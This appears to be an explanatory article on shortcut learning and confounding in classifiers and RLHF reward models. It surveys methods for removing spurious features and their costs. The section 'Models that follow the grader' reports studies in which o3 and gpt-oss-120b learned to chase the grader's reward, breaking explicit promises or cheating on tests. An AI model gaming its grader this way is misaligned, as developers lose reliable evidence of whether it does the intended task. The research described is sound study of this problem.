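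### How optimisation magnifies a small error

A shortcut in an image classifier causes most of its harm when something external changes the images. In RLHF, training the language model changes the texts that the reward model scores, and favours those it scores too highly.

Developers usually limit this by penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and let β be the strength of the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard result for the best model under this penalty:

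π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The reward is in the exponent, and dividing by a small β makes it much larger. Suppose 1% of the original model's answers are padded, and the reward model gives these 0.5 too much but is otherwise indifferent between the answers. In a comparison with an equally good answer, this error raises the predicted chance that people choose the padded one from 50% to 62%. Its effect on the language model depends on β:

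| Penalty strength β | Share of padded answers after optimisation |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% |

Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02 in one of their experiments. Real training may stop well before the optimum, so these figures show which way training pushes the model but not how far it will move.

Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically, and so have the same accuracy on comparison data, can therefore produce different language models.

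The shortcut can also stop predicting quality during training. Among ordinary answers, the longer one may often be better because it covers more. Once the language model writes long answers to every question, length no longer indicates a more complete answer. Developers often check a reward model on a fixed set of answers, and Lamparth and colleagues stress that these can differ greatly from the answers the trained language model later writes. Penalising length can shift the problem to another shortcut, such as sounding confident.

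The error grows gradually during training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is how far its reward lies above the average of the group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple approximation for how much a behaviour is strengthened in each batch of training:

increase = k · (share of answers with the behaviour) · (their average advantage)

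where k is a constant that depends on the training set-up. A behaviour found in 1% of answers is strengthened only a fiftieth as much as one found in half of them with the same average advantage. Growth is therefore slow at first and speeds up as the behaviour spreads. It slows again when nearly all answers have the behaviour, because few are left for them to beat. The report compares predictions of this kind with results from 318 training runs. It concludes that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicts its later frequency better than the earlier frequency alone.

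An irrelevant trait can spread even when the reward contains no error. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a simple model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depends only on each action's hidden quality, but the actions also have a trait that correlates with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, although the reward function was the same in every simulation. Answers could likewise get longer under a perfect reward model if the better answers happened to be longer.

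### Models that follow the grader

Much recent training replaces human choices with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output. A model can then learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of doing the task as the developers intended. This is related to confounding but isn't strictly a case of it, because developers designed the score to correlate with the intended behaviour, and no hidden variable has to cause both. As with confounding, though, high scores and the intended behaviour occur together in training, so good results there don't show which one the model has learned to aim for.

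*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. To separate the two targets, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. Each copy then did coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models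 also sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed less.

Training on cheating had a similar effect in another model, gpt-oss-120b. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that had been taught to cheat on tests for reward. But the effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

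The usual way to expose a shortcut is to add training examples in which it gives the wrong answer. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would work here, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will also get a high reward on the new examples. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. With 100 equally common kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them is useful in 1% of the training, whereas working out what the grader wants may be useful in all of it. Variety could therefore strengthen a general shortcut while weakening local ones, such as relying on the colour of a digit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and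 colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like this one on real models.

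## What removes the dependence on a confounder, and at what cost?

If a developer knows the confounder and has recorded it for every training example, the simplest remedy is to reweight the examples so that it no longer predicts the label. Take the two sites again, where half of the patients come from each site, and 90% are ill at site 1 and 10% at site 0. Each patient gets the weight

weight = P(u) · P(y) / P(u, y)

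where u is the site and y is the diagnosis. The numerator is the share that this combination would have if site and diagnosis were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share:

| Patients | Share of the data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, site 1 | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |
| Healthy, site 0 | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |
| Healthy, site 1 | 5% | 5 | 25% |
| Ill, site 0 | 5% | 5 | 25% |

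Training multiplies each patient's loss by the weight, so one healthy patient at site 1 counts as much as nine ill ones. In the weighted data, half of the patients at each site are ill, and the marker contains no information about the disease. The best predictor now gives an 80% probability of disease if the core sign is present and 20% if it is absent, regardless of the marker. It is right 80% of the time at both sites, and remains so if the relation between site and disease disappears or reverses. But accuracy at the original sites falls from 90% to 80%, and the log loss there doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

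A hospital can recover this loss if it knows its own disease rate. At site 1, the odds of disease before the scan are 9 to 1. The core sign multiplies them by 4, which gives 36 to 1, or a 97% probability of disease. The model that used the marker gave the same prediction, but with this method the hospital can change the starting odds when its disease rate changes. The calculation works because the core sign is equally reliable at both sites.

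Reweighting also makes the estimates noisier, because a few patients get very large weights. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 patients with these weights give about as much precision as 360 with equal weights. If the disease rates were 99% and 1%, the equivalent would be only about 40. Deleting patients until the four groups are equally large is even more wasteful, because it would keep only 200 of the 1,000 in the original example.

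### When some combinations are missing

Reweighting needs overlap, meaning that each site must have both ill and healthy patients. Suppose that every patient at site 1 is ill and every patient at site 0 is healthy. The two rare groups are then empty, so the formula divides by zero for them, and the marker still predicts the disease perfectly however the developer weights the remaining patients. If only one group is missing, such as the healthy patients at site 1, the developer can train on site 0 alone, where the marker never varies, but this discards half of the data.

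A large network can rely on the marker and memorise the exceptions, which brings its loss near zero on every training example. Multiplying that loss by 5 then hardly changes it.

### An adversary for chest X-rays

Another approach is to train the model so that the confounder can't be predicted from its output. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) did this in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, where the confounder was the X-ray view. The rays enter through either the patient's chest, which is usual for portable scanners, or the back. In the Stanford collection used for training, pneumonia was more common in X-rays taken through the back (3.9%) than in those taken through the front (2.1%). It is usually more common in those taken through the front, because the sickest patients need the portable scanner.

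The researchers first trained a DenseNet-121 in the ordinary way. They then added a small second network, the adversary, which receives only the pneumonia score and tries to guess the view. The adversary trains on the whole dataset, then the classifier takes one step that lowers its own loss and raises the adversary's, and the cycle repeats. By the end, the adversary did no better than guessing. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia on new patients from the same collection and on patients from another hospital system:

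| Method | Same collection | Other hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input, averaged out in use | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting X-rays to equalise the rates | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Reweighting | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training lowered AUROC by 0.044 on data from the same source as the training set and raised it by 0.036 on data from elsewhere. Reweighting and deletion did worse than ordinary training on both, but this is weak evidence against them in general. The reweighting was mild, with weights between about 0.6 and 1.15, and ranking patients by X-ray view alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.55 in the training data. Losing that information shouldn't lower AUROC by 0.1, so something else probably went wrong in training. Deletion also removed 77,117 X-rays, 35% of the training data.

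In the causal graph that Janizek and colleagues draw, pneumonia leads to symptoms, symptoms determine the department, and the department determines the scanner and the view. View is therefore partly an effect of the disease and not strictly a confounder, so they expected removing it to reduce accuracy on data from the same source as the training data.

### Which kind of independence?

The adversary in this experiment enforces plain independence, meaning that the score contains no information about the view. This can be the wrong condition. At the two sites, it would rule out a model that follows only the core sign, because that model classifies 74% of the patients at site 1 as ill and 26% at site 0, and its output therefore contains information about the site. It would also rule out a perfect diagnosis, for which the difference is even larger, at 90% and 10%.

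Independence given the label is a better condition here. It requires ill patients to have the same distribution of scores at both sites, and healthy patients to as well. The core-sign model satisfies it because, at each site, it classifies 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients as ill.

Veitch and colleagues prove that the independence condition a model's scores should satisfy depends on the causal structure. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes shadows on a scan, the scores of a model that ignores the shortcut are independent of the shortcut given the label. If the inputs cause the label and a confounder links the label to the shortcut, the scores are independent of the shortcut without conditioning on the label. If selection creates the link instead, the right condition is again independence given the label, provided that, apart from this link, the shortcut feature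 adds no information about the label beyond the core features.

The product reviews illustrate the case where inputs cause the label, since the text of a review influences whether readers vote it helpful. A hypothetical set of 400 reviews has 100 for each combination of informative or uninformative and book or clothing. Book reviews are upbeat and clothing reviews are not. Readers vote a review helpful if it is informative or about a book. A model that scores reviews only on informativeness gives upbeat and other reviews the same average score, as it should. But among the 300 helpful reviews, only half of the upbeat ones are informative, compared with all of the others. Forcing the average scores to match within the helpful reviews would therefore penalise the model the developer wants.

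Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition by adding a penalty to the loss. For plain independence, the penalty measures the distance between the distributions of scores for examples with and without the shortcut. For independence given the label, it measures this distance separately for each label and adds the results. The developer needs a record of the shortcut, or of something close to it, for the training examples.

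Under the rule, the right condition for the X-rays is independence given the diagnosis. The mismatch probably did little harm, because with disease rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, even a perfect diagnosis would barely help predict the view.

### Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee invariance

The developer wants *counterfactual invariance*, meaning the output would stay the same if someone changed only the shortcut. An invariant model meets the matching independence condition, but so can a model that isn't invariant.

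In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a model's output would change if the token were moved. Suppose that a model classifies half of the patients as ill when the token is on the left of the image, and half when it is on the right. Its output is independent of the token. The same data could come from a model that ignores the token, or from one that classifies men as ill when the token is on the left and women when it is on the right. Moving the token would reverse every answer the second model gives.

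They also prove that when all variables are discrete, the only invariant models are almost always those that use no input the shortcut influences. If the shortcut influences every input, only a model that always gives the same answer is invariant. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they report that enforcing these conditions worked well on text. A developer who uses such a penalty should still edit the shortcut in test cases and check whether the output changes.

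### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, also requires a record of the shortcut, but it doesn't require independence. It divides the training data into groups by label and shortcut, then minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. At the two sites, the marker rule is 0% accurate in its worst group and the core rule is 80% accurate in its worst group, so group DRO selects the core rule. In practice, training updates the model on all groups at every step and gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high.

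This method also fails when a network memorises the small groups, because their training loss falls to zero while their test accuracy stays low. Sagawa and colleagues, who developed this version of group DRO, therefore used strong regularisation, which keeps the weights small, or stopped training early. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. The amount added for a group of 8 images is then seven times the amount added for a group of 392.

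Deep feature reweighting requires fewer resources. The developer takes a network trained in the ordinary way and retrains only its last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This works only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature, as they had in the networks trained on images of digits above vehicles. The penalty on large scores described earlier requires no record of the shortcut for training.

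### Looking for what stays the same across environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires a record of the environment each example came from, instead of a record of the shortcut. It looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. In the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce the method, colour matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A matching colour should multiply the odds of the label by 4 in the first and by 9 in the second, so no single weight on colour is right for both. The digit's shape multiplies the odds by 3 in both, so a classifier can still use it.

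Searching for such features directly is too hard, so the usual version of IRM adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty depends on how quickly each environment's loss would change if all the model's scores were multiplied by a common factor that moved away from 1. This rate of change is zero if the scores already have the best scale for that environment. The penalty is the sum of the squared rates, multiplied by a constant λ that sets its strength.

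The choice of environments is crucial. Treating the two sites as environments would fail because the core sign's relation to the label would look unstable too. A patient whose image shows the core sign has a 97% chance of disease at site 1 and a 31% chance at site 0. If the developer first balances the data so that half of the patients at each site are ill, the figure becomes 80% at both.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on text in November 2026. They used book reviews (helpful or not), news articles (four topics) and film plots (thriller or romance), and added a shortcut to each in three ways. In one the label produced the shortcut, in another a hidden coin flip influenced both, and in the third they selected texts so that the two matched. The reliability of the shortcut differed between two training environments, and a final test reversed it. The table averages the accuracy over the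 three collections of text:

| Source of the shortcut | Familiar data, ordinary | Familiar data, IRM | Shortcut reversed, ordinary | Shortcut reversed, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 81.2% | 77.2% | 22.7% | 73.3% |
| Confounder | 82.4% | 76.5% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| Selection | 85.4% | 79.5% | 50.3% | 75.3% |

IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points on familiar data and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 when the shortcut reversed. The largest loss and the smallest gain both came from confounded data. Based on the average figures for confounding, IRM gives a net gain if the shortcut is reversed in more than about a fifth of the cases the model will be used on. For shortcuts that the label produced, the threshold is 7%.

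A small difference between the environments was often enough for IRM to begin discarding the shortcut, though larger differences worked better. IRM relies on these differences, so if the environments are identical, it performs the same as ordinary training.

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a correlation already in the data, between gender and profession in online biographies, which they strengthened by resampling. In one training environment, 99% of people had the gender typical of their profession, and in the other, 80% did. The test data reversed this correlation. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are hard to tell apart, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

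These results are better than IRM's earlier record. In the studies that Grunenwald and colleagues review, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on natural shifts, and it helped little when the environments were simply different genres of text. It did better when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias, as in the 2026 test. That test also trained only one layer on top of a fixed language model. A large network trained in full may satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust.

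### Changing the shortcut on purpose

None of these methods helps when the shortcut matches the label in every example and every environment. In that case, the developer can create the missing combinations of shortcut and label. For example, the developer can add a copy of each X-ray with the other site's token pasted in and the diagnosis unchanged. Each token then appears in half of the images of ill patients and half of the images of healthy ones. This works even if the original data had no examples in the rare groups, because the developer already knows that changing the token doesn't change the diagnosis. The recolouring penalty that helped the networks producing tones for coloured digits relies on the same idea.

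However, the edit has to cover everything that reveals the confounder. Swapping only the token would leave the other clues to the hospital in place.

Researchers can train a network to change features that nobody can edit by hand. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use a network that translates images from one value of an attribute to another, with an extra loss that separates the attribute to be changed from those to be kept. They add the new images to the training data and train the classifier to represent images of the same class similarly. Their method is meant to work with confounding of around 95%, but they note that generating the images gets harder as confounding increases. For example, a generator trained on very few images of cows on sand may change the cow along with the background.

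Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) retrains a classifier on edited images that expose its mistakes. For each image, a generator makes a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's prediction, and an expert checks what changed. Suppose the classifier detects smiles. If a face that wasn't smiling now smiles, the classifier relied on the right feature, and CFKD discards the edited image. If only a watermark got darker, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The method needs no record of the shortcut, but it does need an expert who can judge a great many generated images.

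### Which methods work with little data?

Delzer and Bender (April 2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods under deliberately hard conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 images for training and 200 for choosing settings. Each rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for choosing settings. The nine versions of the data included artificial squares, celebrity faces, tissue from two hospitals and microscope images of ovarian follicles.

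Besides group DRO, deep feature reweighting and CFKD, they tested two methods that look for the shortcut inside the network. Both take images of one class and compute the difference between the network's average internal numbers with and without the shortcut. P-ClArC removes this direction from the internal numbers. RR-ClArC keeps it but penalises the network if its output responds to it. The table averages the results over the nine versions, with correct group labels for the methods that need them:

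| Method | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest group average in six of the nine versions. But Bender is one of its developers, and the comparison gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked, because a network trained on balanced data acted as the expert. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because in most of the tests it had to reuse 32 training images, and the networks usually already classified all of them correctly. On the follicles, with 93 images per group, deep feature reweighting raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

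The ranking also changed on a version of the hospital data in which the confounder was spread unevenly over the two classes. There, CFKD left the group average at 75.4% and lowered the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%, whereas group DRO raised the worst group to 75.6%.

Four of the five methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels automatically with spectral relevance analysis, which computes a heat map of the important regions for each image and groups similar maps together. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and even then the researchers mostly had to draw the groups by hand. For the faces with watermarks, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. On the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few pictures instead of the difference in colour between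 the hospitals.

Wrong labels can make a correction harmful. On the follicle images, RR-ClArC raised the group average to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with automatic labels. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Separating causes of preference in a reward model

Reward models are harder to correct because there is seldom a record of what misled the raters. CausalRM, which Yang and colleagues presented in January 2026, is designed to work without such a record. It splits the language model's internal numbers into a part meant for the causes of human preference and a part for everything else, and the reward depends only on the first part. An adversary is used to predict the raters' choices from the second part, and training makes it fail, much as in the adversarial reward model for raters with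 different objectives. A decoder must still be able to reconstruct the original numbers from the two parts together, and a further penalty limits how much information each part holds.

On dialogue data from the same source as the training data, CausalRM predicted 72.3% of the choices correctly, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On other dialogue datasets, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase appeared at random. Compared with training on clean data, training with the shortcut lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7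 points.

It isn't obvious why this works. The first part is trained to predict choices, and the planted phrase predicts them very well, so nothing in the training objective distinguishes the phrase from a real cause. Limiting information seems to account for much of the effect, since an older model that did this without the split lost only 4.0 points.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that the intended factors can be separated from the spurious ones under either of two sets of conditions. In the first, the developer has a record of the spurious attribute, such as length, and that attribute varies enough to affect everything spurious in the text. The second requires no such record, but it does require several raters. Every rater must care about all the intended factors, and no spurious factor may sway all of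 them. If every rater likes long answers, the method can't distinguish length from quality. Ordinary preference data often mixes many people's choices without recording who made them, so the second approach also requires better records, in this case of which rater made each choice.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Removing one shortcut may make a model rely more on another. In the exam example, the price of a student's phone stood in for the parents' income and got 80% of the weight that belonged to income. Suppose the data also include the price of the student's shoes, which reflects income equally well. The regression then gives each price a weight of 0.44. If the developer deletes the phone price, the weight on the shoe price rises to 0.80, so the total weight on features that don't affect the score falls only from 0.89 to 0.80.

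In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues showed that this happens in RLHF and called it reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model against a standard reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token (word fragment) in an answer. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. This is probably because expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway.

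The usual tests of a reward model would miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The difference appears only in the answers the language model writes after training. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's answers, regardless of which one the correction targeted. In their experiment, answers got shorter and multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have seen no harm.

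### The case against using only causal features

A more basic objection is that removing non-causal features may not help in practice. In Nastl and Hardt's 2024 benchmark of 16 tabular datasets, mentioned earlier, models that used all available variables were more accurate than models restricted to plausible causes, even in new settings. If that holds generally, removing everything non-causal reduces accuracy without any benefit in return.

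One answer is that the argument for causal features concerns the worst case. At the two sites, the core sign keeps its accuracy however the relation between site and disease changes, while the marker's accuracy can fall sharply. If the relation usually changes only a little, the marker will be more accurate in most comparisons, including benchmarks of ordinary changes between places or years. But the marker may still be unsafe to use in a hospital where the relation might reverse.

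The objection also applies to a stricter rule than most of these methods follow, which is to use only causes of the outcome. Pneumonia causes the shadow on a scan, so a model restricted to the causes of pneumonia couldn't use the scan at all. Group DRO, IRM and edited images let the model use such features and target a relation that the developer knows or suspects is unstable. On tabular data, people also have to decide by hand which variables are causes. In the tabular tests in *When Shift Happens* (2025), the strictest models recovered most of their lost accuracy once the researchers added variables that were arguably causes.

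Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model in training is also the best invariant model in a new setting, but a model that isn't invariant may still do better there. The proof requires each label to be as common in the new setting as in training. When the inputs cause the label and a confounder is present, it also requires the confounder's effect to simply add to the effect of the core features. If the two interact, the relation between the core features and the label can change between settings.

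An experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues shows the trade-off within a single model. They inserted the names of two actors into 5% of film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A strong IRM penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%. But it lowered accuracy on the original reviews, without inserted names, from 75.9% to 71.6%, probably because it also suppressed words that the model treats as similar in meaning to the names. A penalty a tenth as strong reduced the effect of misleading names by only about a fifth, and accuracy across all test conditions rose slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%.
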